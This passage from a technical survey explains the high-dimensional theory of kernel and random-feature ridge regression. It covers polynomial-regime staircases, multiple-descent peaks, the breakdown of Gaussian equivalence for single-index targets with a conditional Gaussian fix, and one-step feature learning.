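Kᵢⱼ = q(xᵢ·xⱼ/d), where q(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …

For random features, the Hermite series for the covariance of two features gives aₖ = μₖ². Other inner-product kernels have different coefficients, such as aₖ = 1/k! for the exponential kernel q(t) = eᵗ.

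El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved that when n is of order d and the inputs are isotropic, K is close to

(a₀ + a₂/d)**11**ᵀ + a₁XXᵀ/d + (a₂ + a₃ + …)I.

The operator norm of the difference goes to zero for the same reason as it does for the second-moment matrix of random features, with examples in place of weight vectors.

For the exponential kernel, the weight on the identity is e − 2, or about 0.718. When n is of order d, predictions from this kernel therefore resemble those of ridge regression on the raw inputs with a built-in penalty of 0.718. El Karoui concluded that nonlinear kernel methods may behave like linear ones in high dimension.

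Cheng and Singer, in *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices* (2012), studied another scaling, in which the function acts on xᵢ·xⱼ/√d and the result is divided by √n. The scaled inner products are of order one, so the function's behaviour near zero no longer determines the matrix. The limiting spectrum matches that of a sum of two unrelated matrices. The first comes from the linear part of the function and has eigenvalues that follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, while the second comes from the remainder and has eigenvalues that follow the semicircle law, like those of a symmetric matrix of independent entries. The nonlinearity therefore acts as a full matrix of noise instead of a multiple of the identity. The theorem covers only the density of the eigenvalues, so it does not give a prediction error.

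### Why the linear approximation breaks down

El Karoui's approximation treats every term above the linear one as a multiple of the identity. Its accuracy depends on how n compares with the number of polynomials of each degree. Let Nₖ be the number of independent degree-k polynomials in d variables that are uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. Nₖ is about dᵏ/k!. For inputs on a sphere with d = 100, N₁ = 100, N₂ = 5,049 and N₃ = 171,600.

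Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, analysed Qₖ, the matrix that the degree-k polynomials contribute to K, for inputs on a sphere or with coordinates ±1. The eigenvalues of Qₖ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio ψ = n/Nₖ, so the nonzero ones lie between (1 − √ψ)² and (1 + √ψ)².

For the quadratic part at d = 100, this gives three different situations:

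- With n = 100, the eigenvalues lie between 0.74 and 1.30, which is roughly an identity matrix.
- With n = 5,049, they lie between 0 and 4, so the matrix is far from an identity.
- With n = 50,000, only 5,049 of them are nonzero, and these lie between 4.6 and 17.2.

In the last case, the quadratic part has a few large eigenvalues that grow with n, and a fixed penalty has little effect on them. The model then fits the quadratic part of the target almost exactly.

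### Learning one degree at a time

Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari proved that if n lies well between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, kernel ridge regression on the sphere fits the best degree-k polynomial approximation to the target and nothing of higher degree. The higher-degree part of the target acts as label noise during training, and its variance remains as test error. The error therefore falls in steps as n grows.

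Suppose a noiseless target at d = 100 has linear, quadratic and cubic parts with variances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With n = 1,000, the error predicted by the staircase is 0.5, because the model learns only the linear part. With n = 50,000, the model also learns the quadratic part, and the predicted error falls to 0.2.

These are limiting values. For finite d, one can put the kernel's eigenvalues (aₖ/Nₖ, repeated Nₖ times for each degree k) into the effective-penalty equation for ridge regression. The table gives the result for the exponential kernel without an explicit penalty.

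| | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each linear coefficient recovered | 93% | almost 100% |
| Share of each quadratic coefficient recovered | 12% | 96% |
| Share of each cubic coefficient recovered | 0.1% | 19% |
| Test error | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Staircase limit | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The steps are gradual at this size. At n = 50,000 the model has already begun to learn the cubic part, with fewer than a third as many examples as cubic coefficients.

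### A possible peak at every degree

The staircase result does not cover the steps themselves, where n is proportional to Nₖ. There, Misiakiewicz showed, the kernel matrix splits into three parts. The degrees below k contribute a low-rank matrix with very large eigenvalues, degree k contributes aₖQₖ, and the higher degrees contribute a multiple of the identity. The test error converges to

Fₖ²·B + (τ² + F₍>ₖ₎²)·V + F₍>ₖ₎²,

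where Fₖ² is the variance of the degree-k part of the target, F₍>ₖ₎² is the variance of everything above it, and τ² is the variance of the label noise. B and V are the functions from the wide limit of the proportional regime, with n/Nₖ in place of n/d. The built-in penalty becomes

κₖ = (aₖ₊₁ + aₖ₊₂ + … + λ)/aₖ.

The problem at degree k has the same form as the linear problem, with the polynomials of degree k as inputs. V peaks at n = Nₖ, and the peak is higher when κₖ is smaller. Without an explicit penalty, κ₁ is 0.363 for the ReLU kernel but κ₂ is only 0.142, because little of the ReLU lies above degree two. As a result, V is about 0.44 at n = N₁ and 0.90 at n = N₂.

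The peak can appear even if the target has no part of degree k. The next table uses the same finite-size calculation for the ReLU kernel at d = 100, with no explicit penalty, a linear target of variance 1 and label noise of variance 0.5.

| n | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

(The value at n = 300 is slightly above the 0.19 of the proportional limit because the quadratic terms still matter a little at d = 100.)

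Going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples more than triples the error. By 1,000 examples the model has learned the linear target fairly well. With 5,000 it has about as many examples as quadratic coefficients, so it fits the noise with quadratic functions. Its estimates of those coefficients approach zero, their true value, only with many more examples. A suitable penalty prevents the rise in error. At n = 5,000, adding λ = 0.75 to the diagonal of K lowers the predicted error from 0.46 to 0.017.

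Xiao and colleagues also computed these curves in 2022 and found that peaks can occur at each integer power of d. The theory accounts for the several peaks of different sizes seen in earlier experiments.

### The Gaussian model that survives

Misiakiewicz proved that kernel ridge regression has the same limiting test error as a linear regression on Gaussian variables. The linear regression replaces each basis polynomial of the input with an independent Gaussian variable of the same variance, and the target becomes a linear function of these variables. This is still an equivalent Gaussian model, with matching means and covariances, but a quadratic polynomial of the input now has its own Gaussian variable. That variable carries information about the label, so the quadratic part is no longer pure noise.

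With n of order d², it is not obvious that this replacement works, because the roughly d²/2 quadratic polynomials are all functions of the same d coordinates. It is not enough for the features to be uncorrelated with equal variances, as a counterexample by Misiakiewicz shows. The inputs have coordinates ±1, and each feature is a product of k distinct coordinates among the first d − 1, multiplied by (x_d − 1)/√2. These features are uncorrelated with variance one, but they all vanish when x_d = 1. The squared length of the feature vector is therefore zero half of the time and twice its average otherwise, and the Marchenko–Pastur law fails.

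The ordinary products avoid this because each depends on only k coordinates. A weighted average of their pairwise products has variance of order 1/d, so it hardly changes from one input to the next. The proof relies on this property, which independent Gaussian variables share.

The result has two main restrictions. It requires inputs that are uniform on the sphere or on the vertices of the hypercube, whereas El Karoui's theorem allows inputs with unequal variances. It also assumes that the target's coefficients of degree k and above are random, so it describes typical targets, while the staircase result holds for every fixed target away from the steps.

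*An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (Lu and Yau, 2022) extends Cheng and Singer's result to n of order dᵏ. At this scale, the kernel matrix behaves like its degree-k polynomial approximation plus an independent noise matrix that replaces the higher-degree terms.

### When the number of features is finite

With finitely many features, p limits what the model can represent and n limits what it can learn. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, calculated the test error when n and p each grow like any power of d. Their summary is a rule of thumb. If R(n, p) is the test error, then

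R(n, p) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, p)}.

The smaller of n and p therefore determines the highest degree that the model learns. In the example with variances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, unlimited features and 1,000 examples gave an error of 0.52. A similar calculation gives 0.50 for 1,000 features and unlimited examples. With 1,000 features and 50,000 examples, the error is about 0.51, so most of the extra data does little to reduce it.

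The rule fails when n and p are close, because the peak at n = p remains. If both are of order dᵏ for a whole number k, Mei and Montanari's formula for the proportional regime still applies once p/d is replaced by p/Nₖ, n/d by n/Nₖ, and μ1 and μ★ by the sizes of the activation's degree-k and higher-degree parts. If both grow like d¹·⁵, the model has learned the linear part but cannot yet learn any of the quadratic part. The error then depends on n and p only through their ratio. As n increases past p, the error rises to a peak and then falls back to its earlier value.

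A large multiple of n features is usually enough to match the kernel method, and increasing the number of features to a higher power of d brings no further gain. Hu and colleagues also found cases where fewer features are better. For the noisy linear target above, with n = 5,000 and no penalty, infinitely many ReLU features give an error of 0.46, but 1,000 features give only about 0.17. The smaller model cannot fit the noise as closely, but it is still wide enough to represent a linear function. With the best λ for each n and p, the error never rises as either grows.

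Hu and colleagues also state an equivalent Gaussian model for this setting, which replaces the polynomials of the input and of the weight vectors with Gaussian variables. They prove the error formula for random features in full but omit the parallel proof for the Gaussian model. In simulations at d = 50 with n and p of order d², the training errors, test errors and singular values of the two models matched closely. The equivalence here relies on the squared loss and the ridge penalty, since in general it fails for other losses at this scale.

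The theorem also yields an estimate of the error on fresh labels, known as generalised cross-validation. Let Z be the n × p matrix of training features divided by √p. The estimate is the mean squared training error divided by the square of (λ/n) tr[(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹]. It can be computed from the training set alone, without knowing the target function or the noise level.

### Simulations across several powers of d

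Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2025), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, reached a similar conclusion with the replica method, for Gaussian inputs and a random polynomial teacher. When p is of order dᴸ, their surrogate model keeps the activation's terms up to degree L and replaces the rest with Gaussian noise. For L = 1, this is the noisy linear model.

The calculation is not a proof, because it assumes that the scores are Gaussian and that different degrees occupy perpendicular directions in feature space. But it keeps the ratios for every degree at once, so a single curve can cover several steps of the staircase.

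Most of the tests used d = 30, where there are about 450 quadratic and 4,500 cubic coefficients. The results are usually averages over 50 runs. The main experiments were classification tasks with the squared loss, p = 10,000 features and up to about 100,000 examples. The activation was the ELU, which equals u for positive u and eᵘ − 1 for negative u.

- **Linear and quadratic teacher.** The error fell once when n was of order d and again when it was of order d². It then rose to a peak near n = p. The theoretical curve followed the simulations closely.
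- **Linear teacher.** The error fell at n of order d, then rose to a peak around d²/2 as the model fitted quadratic terms that were not there, and later peaked again near n = p. At that last peak the theory was only qualitatively right.
- **Cubic teacher.** A ReLU model stayed at 50% error for every n, because the ReLU's degree-three coefficient is zero. The ELU's is not, and the ELU model learned the task.
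- **Varying the number of features.** With n = 10,000 and the linear and quadratic teacher, truncating the theory at degree one, two or three gave the right error for p of order d, d² or d³ respectively.

The cubic teacher shows that the activation, as well as n and p, limits what the model can learn. The model can learn a component of a given degree only if the activation contains that degree, and the built-in penalty depends on the activation's higher degrees. In a test with a linear teacher, the best number of features was above n when n was 40 but below n when n was 200 or 400. This agrees with the ReLU calculation above, where extra features made it easier to fit noise.

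The theory assumes large dimensions, so the good agreement at d = 30 is encouraging. But this agreement applies only to unstructured inputs, and the mismatch near n = p shows that the approximations introduce error.

### Formulas that need no scaling regime

All of these limits require a choice of how n and p grow with d, and a single data set is not enough to determine that choice. The handwritten-digit set MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. That is about 77 images per pixel, but only about one image for every five coefficients of a quadratic function of the pixels, so MNIST could belong to the proportional regime, the quadratic regime or something in between.

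Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, removed the choice. Their formula takes n, p, the penalty λ on the sum of squared errors, the target's coefficients and the eigenvalues sᵢ of the feature map, which for random features on the sphere are μₖ²/Nₖ, each repeated Nₖ times. The input dimension enters only through the eigenvalues. The central equation determines an effective penalty ν, and it can be rearranged as

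(n − T)(p − T) = λp/ν, with T = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + ν).

T measures how many directions the model effectively fits. As λ goes to zero, T approaches the smaller of n and p. The model first fits the directions with the largest eigenvalues, normally the low-degree polynomials, which produces the staircase. As p goes to infinity, the equation becomes n − λ/ν = T, the effective-penalty equation for ordinary ridge regression.

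With high probability, the true error differs from the formula by a relative amount of order 1/√n + 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. This relative bound remains informative when the error itself is tiny, whereas the earlier theorems guarantee only that the absolute difference vanishes.

The proof assumes that certain sums over the eigenfunctions of the feature map stay close to their averages, with an exponentially small probability of a large deviation. Many nonlinear feature maps do not satisfy this assumption, and the theorem does not yet cover the standard case of inputs and weights on the sphere. Defilippis and colleagues expect that a longer argument would cover this case. Their numerical tests on real and synthetic data suggest that the result holds more widely than the proof shows.

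The formula also helps determine how many random features are enough. In 2017, Rudi and Rosasco proved that roughly √n features can match kernel ridge regression, far fewer than the multiple of n that Hu and colleagues require. But Rudi and Rosasco keep d fixed, assume a target that suits the kernel, and study how fast the error shrinks, ignoring constant factors, whereas Hu and colleagues let d grow and study the exact error, which need not shrink at all. Defilippis and colleagues study the rate when the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients decay like powers of their index, and derive the smallest number of features that still achieves the best possible rate.

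## Why does the equivalence fail for simple targets at quadratic sample sizes?

With the squared loss, a Gaussian surrogate still predicts the right errors when n and p are of order d². With other losses, it can fail even for isotropic Gaussian inputs when the label depends only on a single projection u·x, although it works when the label is a random quadratic function of all the coordinates. Wen and colleagues analysed this failure in December 2025 and proposed a corrected surrogate.

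### Regression on all quadratic polynomials

Their first example has no random weights. The features are all d(d+1)/2 quadratic polynomials of the input, namely (xᵢ² − 1)/√2 for each coordinate and xᵢxⱼ for each pair. A readout then amounts to a symmetric d × d matrix B, and the score is

(xᵀBx − tr B)/√2.

Rotating an isotropic Gaussian input does not change its distribution, so we can use the eigenvectors of B as coordinates. The score becomes

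Σᵢ bᵢ(Gᵢ² − 1)/√2,

where the bᵢ are the eigenvalues of B and the Gᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. Its variance is Σbᵢ². If many eigenvalues contribute and none dominates, the sum is close to Gaussian. If B = uuᵀ for a unit vector u, only one term is left, (G² − 1)/√2 with G = u·x, which is a chi-squared variable shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

That score is positive only when |G| > 1, which has probability 0.32. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is positive with probability 0.5. The next table shows how this gap closes as r grows, when B has r equal positive eigenvalues and the variance stays at 1.

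| Directions r | Fourth moment of the score | Probability that the score is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3.12 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.5 |

Nualart and Peccati proved that a polynomial of Gaussian variables with a single Hermite degree, mean 0 and variance 1 approaches a Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment approaches 3. For a random B, the fourth moment is about 3 + 24/d, so the polynomial approaches a Gaussian as d grows.

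Now fit ridge regression to noiseless labels from a target matrix B★ of unit size. The fitted matrix is αB★ plus a remainder whose largest eigenvalue goes to zero, so the remainder adds Gaussian noise of some size s to the score. The target's own part keeps its shape:

- For a spread-out target, which behaves like a Gaussian variable G₁, the score is close to αG₁ + sG₂.
- For the single-index target (G² − 1)/√2, the score is close to α(G² − 1)/√2 + sG₂.

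For example, with α = 0.8 and s = 0.6, the mean squared error is (1 − 0.8)² + 0.6² = 0.40 in both the Gaussian and single-index cases. But if we use the score to predict the target's sign, the error rates differ. In the Gaussian case the correlation is 0.8, so the error is arccos(0.8)/π, or 20.5%. In the single-index case, averaging over G gives about 24%. The baseline error from always guessing the more common class also differs, at 32% in the single-index case and 50% under the Gaussian surrogate.

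### Spread-out weights are no longer enough

Hu and Lu's proof for the proportional regime requires that no readout weight be very large. When p is of order d², a readout that meets this condition can still give a non-Gaussian score.

The quadratic part of a random features score is μ2 times the expression above, with

B = Σⱼ θⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ.

Let θⱼ be proportional to (wⱼ·u)² − 1/d, scaled so that θ has length one. Every weight is then at most of order (log p)/√p, so the readout relies on no single feature. But uᵀBu = Σⱼθⱼ(wⱼ·u)² is about √(2p)/d. This shrinks like 1/√d when p is proportional to d, so the chi-squared part disappears, whereas it is about 1 when p = d²/2.

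The quadratic term (G² − 1)/√2 barely affects any individual feature. Its coefficient in feature j is μ2(wⱼ·u)², which for the ReLU at d = 100 is typically about 0.003, while the feature's standard deviation is 0.58. The model recovers the quadratic direction by adding up thousands of these small contributions. It generally does so when this helps predict the label, as it does for a single-index label with a quadratic part.

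### The four-way experiment

Wen and colleagues compared two targets, using ReLU features with d = 50, n = 1,250 and λ = 10⁻³. The single-index target was

1 + 2He₂(u·x) + He₃(u·x).

The other target had the same constant and the same variance at degrees two and three, but its random coefficients were spread over all polynomials of those degrees. The Gaussian surrogate gives identical predictions for both targets. They trained on each target with the squared or the hinge loss and measured the squared error or the 0-1 error, which counts wrong signs.

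For the random polynomial, the surrogate was right in all four combinations. For the single-index target, it was right in only one:

| Training loss | Squared test error | 0-1 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | surrogate correct | surrogate wrong |
| Hinge | surrogate wrong | surrogate wrong |

The top right entry is the effect described above: the two models have the same readout, but the sign of the score depends on the score's whole distribution. In the bottom left, the readouts differ. Second moments determine the average effect of adding a training example only when the loss is squared. With the hinge loss, that effect depends on how often yω falls below 1 and by how much, where ω is the example's score under the fit made without it. A chi-squared part in the score changes both. The two models therefore have different overlaps, and the equivalence predicts even the squared error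 incorrectly.

In a second simulation, with the activation x², the squared loss, n = 2,500 and p = 1,250, the histogram of test scores was close to Gaussian for the random target and visibly non-Gaussian for the single-index target.

### When the plain surrogate is safe

In the quadratic regime, Gaussian equivalence holds if the training and test losses are both squared, or if the label has no component that depends on a few linear projections of the input. Otherwise it can fail.

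Wen and colleagues make "component" precise by writing the label as a function of a fixed number of signals plus noise. Each signal is a polynomial of a single Hermite degree with a fourth moment close to 3. Linear signals u·x always qualify because they are exactly Gaussian. The second part of the rule requires that the label have no linear signals.

- The label sign(u·x) has one linear signal, as does every single-index label. A function of a few projections has a few.
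- The label sign(Q), where Q is a spread-out quadratic form, has none, so the plain surrogate works even for classification.
- A quadratic form with one dominant eigenvalue splits into a linear signal u·x, through its square, and a spread-out remainder.
- The product (u·x)g(x), with g a polynomial of one pure Hermite degree, also contains a linear signal, although g may involve every coordinate.

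The equivalence can fail for simple targets at quadratic sample sizes, but does not always do so. If the target is exactly u·x and the training loss is squared, the labels are uncorrelated with the quadratic features. The fitted score then has no chi-squared component along u, so the plain surrogate should also give the right classification error.

The choice of signals matters because one label can be described in several ways. For y = He₂(u·x) with a general loss, a surrogate that replaces He₂(u·x) by a Gaussian fails in the proportional regime, while one that treats u·x as the Gaussian signal is correct. In the quadratic regime, the second surrogate also fails because it draws the quadratic parts of the features independently of u·x. Those parts then carry no information about the label, whereas real quadratic features do. The claim about squared losses therefore needs the surrogate that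 matches the covariance of the label itself with every feature, as in the four-way experiment.

### The conditional Gaussian model

The repair is to leave the informative direction alone. Let G = u·x be the signal in a single-index label. In the conditional Gaussian model, the label is the same function of G as before, and the features are

μ0**1** + μ1r₁G + μ2r₂(G² − 1)/√2 + g̃.

The vectors r₁ and r₂ have entries wⱼ·u and (wⱼ·u)². The last term g̃ is a Gaussian vector independent of G, with three parts:

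- the linear part of the features in the directions perpendicular to u, with coefficient μ1
- the quadratic part with the He₂(u·x) component removed, with coefficient μ2
- independent noise in each feature, whose variance is the total of all the squared Hermite coefficients above degree two.

The features differ from those of the plain surrogate only in that (G² − 1)/√2 replaces one Gaussian variable, and both have variance one. The covariance of the features is unchanged, so squared losses give the same answer in both models. For s informative directions, the model keeps the s projections and their s(s+1)/2 quadratic polynomials exact and makes everything else Gaussian. With no linear signals, it reduces to the plain surrogate.

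The product of G with another coordinate, such as Gx₂ where x₂ is a coordinate perpendicular to u, is uncorrelated with G but not independent of it, since its size is proportional to |G|. The model still treats such products as independent Gaussians. The proof justifies this by showing that the fitted readout gives them vanishing weight in the score.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem is that the minimum of the training objective has the same limit for random features and for the conditional Gaussian model, with an error of order d^(−c) for some unspecified c > 0. A second theorem shows that the two models' test errors also have the same limit. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, the weight vectors are uniform on the sphere, and n and p are of order d². The other conditions are more restrictive.

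| Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Convex training loss with three bounded derivatives | Covers the logistic loss but not the hinge loss; the squared loss needs small changes to the proof |
| Penalty λ no smaller than an inverse power of log d | Excludes exact interpolation, though λ = d^(−c) for small c is also possible |
| Polynomial activation | Excludes the ReLU; fast enough decay of the Hermite coefficients would do |
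| Linear coefficient μ1 of order d^(−c), with 0 < c < ½ | Excludes every activation that stays fixed as d grows |
| Both labels possible at every signal value (classification) | Excludes noiseless labels |
| Smooth test loss, extra curvature in the training loss, and a differentiable limit (test error only) | Excludes the 0-1 error as such |

The condition on μ1 looks the strangest. Wen and colleagues call it technical and use it to limit the large eigenvalues that the linear part creates in the feature covariance. Those eigenvalues still grow with d under this condition, so the model can learn the linear part of the target.

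All the simulations described above break at least one of these conditions, since they use the ReLU or x², and some use the hinge loss. The conditional Gaussian predictions still matched them. This match at d = 50 is good evidence that the conditions are needed only for the proof, as was the case with Hu and Lu's earlier restriction to odd activations.

### How the proof works

The proof swaps training examples one at a time, as in the proportional regime, but three things make it harder. The features are no longer sub-Gaussian, so their tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. Their Hermite parts depend on one another because they are functions of the same input. The second-moment matrix has one eigenvalue of order d² and, for a fixed activation, d more of order d, so a small error in the readout along the corresponding eigenvectors can change the score a lot.

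Wen and colleagues deal with this by going through an intermediate model in two phases.

The first phase of the proof goes from random features to the intermediate model by replacing only the parts of degree three and higher with Gaussian noise. It uses a partial central limit theorem, which makes some Hermite parts Gaussian while keeping their joint distribution with the others. The theorem holds for all readouts whose largest weight is at most about d^(−1/4) and whose projections on the large-eigenvalue directions stay bounded. To show that the fitted readout is of this kind, the proof deletes one feature, refits, and uses the ridge penalty to bound the weight that feature could have had.

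The second phase goes from the intermediate model to the conditional Gaussian one by replacing the quadratic part away from the informative directions. By the eigenvalue argument above, this requires that B = Σθⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ have no large eigenvalue away from those directions. To check every such direction v at once, the proof removes v from all the inputs and weight vectors and refits. The refitted readout is independent of the numbers wⱼ·v, so with this readout Σθⱼ(wⱼ·v)² is close to (1/d)Σθⱼ, with fluctuations of order ‖θ‖/d, and both terms vanish. The original readout must then be close to the refitted one. This argument fails for the informative direction u because removing u changes the labels.

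### Consequences for classification

Conditional on G, the features are Gaussian, so the min-max theorem applies and reduces the problem to a number of scalars that does not grow with d. Some consequences follow from the form of the score alone. Given G, the score is

a + bG + c(G² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian noise,

with constants a, b and c from the fit. The classifier is equally likely to answer +1 or −1 where the first three terms add up to zero. This is a quadratic equation in G, so the boundary consists of at most two parallel hyperplanes. If the score were jointly Gaussian with G, its average would be linear in G, and there would be only one.

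In a test with d = 30 and n = 2,250, the true class depended on whether |G| was above or below 1, with G taken along a direction that combined two coordinates. The simulated classifiers' probability of answering +1 varied with G as the theory predicted.

The second consequence concerns the interpolation threshold, the ratio p/n at which the training data become linearly separable. Wen and colleagues tested this with d = 50, n = 1,125 and labels from a logistic rule applied to a cubic polynomial of u·x. They varied the signal strength and the polynomial's constant term, running 60 trials per setting. The transition was sharp and matched the conditional Gaussian prediction, while the plain surrogate predicted the wrong location. When the signal strength is zero, the labels are coin flips and the threshold is again Cover's value, p/n = 1/2.

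The third consequence is double descent in the logistic loss. With d = 40, n = 1,200 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the training loss fell steadily as the number of features grew, while the test loss rose to a peak and then fell. The conditional Gaussian model reproduces these curves too.

The explicit formulas are to appear in a companion paper that was in preparation at the end of 2025. A second companion is to treat general powers of d. When n and p are of order d³ or more, the surrogate must keep more than the linear signals exact, because the features can then also represent nonlinear functions of the higher-degree signals.

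These results limit where some earlier calculations apply, but do not refute them. Aguirre-López and colleagues assumed Gaussian scores at every power of d, which is safe under the rule for both their random polynomial teachers and the squared loss.

### Work in 2026

A more general account of the non-Gaussian score comes from Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*. They split the fitted readout into its average over training sets, m, and a fluctuation around m. For a fresh feature vector φ, the score is then close to

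m·φ + (independent Gaussian noise).

The fluctuation always contributes Gaussian noise, so the score is Gaussian exactly when m·φ is Gaussian. In the quadratic example, m is αuuᵀ, the part proportional to the target, and m·φ is the chi-squared term.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also separate two claims that are easy to run together, that the score is Gaussian and that a Gaussian surrogate predicts the error. For ridge regression on a linear target, their formula for the error contains only the mean and covariance of the features, so the second claim holds even where the first fails. They tested this with 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution, 50 examples, and the loss

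(1 − η)(score − y)² + η|score − y|.

The surrogate was correct at η = 0, even though the scores were visibly non-Gaussian. Its predictions were wrong for η > 0, so the equivalence can fail even when the loss is not a classification loss.

Their derivation rests on a conjectured extension of the min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data and assumes that the eigenvalues of the feature covariance stay bounded. Random features in the quadratic regime violate the second assumption. Their result therefore agrees with the conditional Gaussian model only in form, and neither result implies the other. Yaakoubi and colleagues also identify a complication that does not arise in the quadratic regime. If the variance of the remaining features depends on the informative projection, the score mixes Gaussians of different widths and is non-Gaussian even when its conditional mean is constant.

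Theorists still use the plain equivalence at this scale. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) conjectures that it holds for the training dynamics of networks with a quadratic activation, with Gaussian matrices replacing the quadratic features. In simulations, the errors of the two models agreed throughout gradient descent. The paper leaves open how far the equivalence extends, but the rule above suggests that it may fail when the target has a few dominant directions and the loss is not the squared loss.

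## What happens once the first layer is trained?

The equivalence requires the rows of W to be nearly perpendicular to one another, and none of them may point along the target's direction. A random W almost always meets both conditions. Gradient descent makes both conditions less likely to hold, because it moves every row along the same line, and that line depends on the labels. Whether the equivalence still holds after training depends on how far the rows move.

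### One gradient step

Ba and colleagues analysed the simplest case that involves any training of the first layer. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√p) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

with rows wⱼ of length about one and random output weights aⱼ of size about 1/√p. They take one gradient step on W, using the squared loss on n examples and leaving the aⱼ alone. Then they fit a new readout by ridge regression on n fresh examples. The fresh examples keep the updated matrix W₁ independent of the data used for the readout. The activation has μ0 = 0 and μ1 ≠ 0.

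The downhill direction for row j is

(aⱼ/(n√p)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Two facts simplify it. Before training, f(xᵢ) is only of order 1/√p, so the bracket is close to yᵢ. The slope σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) has mean μ1, by integration by parts, and its fluctuations mostly cancel in the sum over examples. This leaves

μ1(aⱼ/√p) b, with b = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Each row of W moves along b by an amount proportional to its aⱼ, so the change in W is close to a rank-one matrix. Ba and colleagues prove that the relative error of this approximation, in operator norm, is at most of order (log n)²/√n.

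For a single-index target y = f(ξ·x), the average of b is f₁ξ, where f₁ = E[Gf(G)] is the linear coefficient of the target. Sampling noise adds about (d/n)E[y²] to the squared length of b. The cosine of the angle between b and ξ is therefore

f₁/√(f₁² + (d/n)E[y²]).

For a tanh target this is 0.69 when n = d and 0.89 when n = 4d. If the target has no linear part, then f₁ = 0 and b is pure noise.

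Ba and colleagues multiply the gradient by η√p, where η is the step size. Row j then moves by ημ₁aⱼb, a distance of order η/√p.

### Small steps keep the model linear

When η is of order one, the rank-one change is as large in operator norm as W, and it can produce a spike in the singular values of W₁. Ba and colleagues show that the spike appears when ημ1‖b‖ exceeds (p/d)^(1/4). For tanh features, a noiseless linear target, n = 4d and p = 2d, this gives a threshold of η ≈ 1.76. At η = 4, the top singular vector of W₁ has a cosine of about 0.82 with ξ.

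After a small training step, the weight matrix clearly contains the target's direction, but the noisy linear model still predicts the test error. Each row has moved by only about 1/√p, so the rows are still nearly perpendicular. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues prove that the equivalence holds after any fixed number of steps of this size, with the trained matrix in place of the random one.

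The network's test error therefore still cannot fall below that of the best linear predictor, the floor described in the opening section. But one step brings the error closer to that floor for every value of n/d and p/d, unless η, μ1 or the target's linear coefficient is zero. The gain disappears when p/d is very large, where random features already do well without training.

Simulations at d = 512 agreed with these predictions. In one, a ReLU network took 50 steps with η = 0.2, and the noisy linear model tracked its error early in training. With longer training, the prediction could fail. The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps as n grows, so it does not rule this out.

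### Where the nonlinear terms come in

Ba and colleagues also showed that when η is of order √p, the error can fall below that of the best linear model, and they asked where between the two step sizes they studied this change happens. A quick way to find out is to expand the second-moment matrix of the features in a series whose k-th term contains the k-th powers of the entries of WWᵀ. With a random W, the terms beyond the linear one add only noise and a small change to the constant term.

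After the step, the inner product of rows j and l contains an extra η²μ1²‖b‖²aⱼaₗ, which is of order η²/p. Its k-th power is a rank-one matrix with an eigenvalue proportional to η²ᵏ Σⱼaⱼ²ᵏ, which is of order η²ᵏp¹⁻ᵏ. This reaches order one when

η ≈ p^((k−1)/(2k)).

The quadratic term therefore starts to matter at p^(1/4), the cubic term at p^(1/3) and the quartic term at p^(3/8). The thresholds approach √p as the degree grows.

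In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove that these thresholds are correct. Between two consecutive thresholds, the feature matrix is close to the untrained one plus a fixed number of rank-one terms, and the k-th term depends on the input x through (b·x)ᵏ. Replacing the trained features with this sum does not change the limiting training or test error. Moniri and colleagues then apply Gaussian equivalence only to the untrained part.

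| Step size η | Value at p = 10,000 | Degrees learned along b | What predicts the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below p^(1/4) | below 10 | 1 | noisy linear model plus a linear spike |
| p^(1/4) to p^(1/3) | 10 to 22 | 1 and 2 | noisy linear model plus two spikes |
| p^(1/3) to p^(3/8) | 22 to 32 | 1 to 3 | noisy linear model plus three spikes |
| of order √p | 100 | no fixed limit | conditional Gaussian model |

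The thresholds are rates, so the middle column ignores constant factors.

As the step size η grows, the limiting error drops at each threshold and stays constant in between. The error also depends on the first batch of data, through the cosine between b and ξ. The gain from the linear part of the target is proportional to f₁² times the square of that cosine. The extra gain from the quadratic part is proportional to f₂² times its fourth power, where f₂ is the target's quadratic coefficient. For the tanh cosines above, the fourth power is 0.23 at n = d and 0.62 at n = 4d. Noise in b therefore reduces the quadratic gain by a larger factor than the linear gain.

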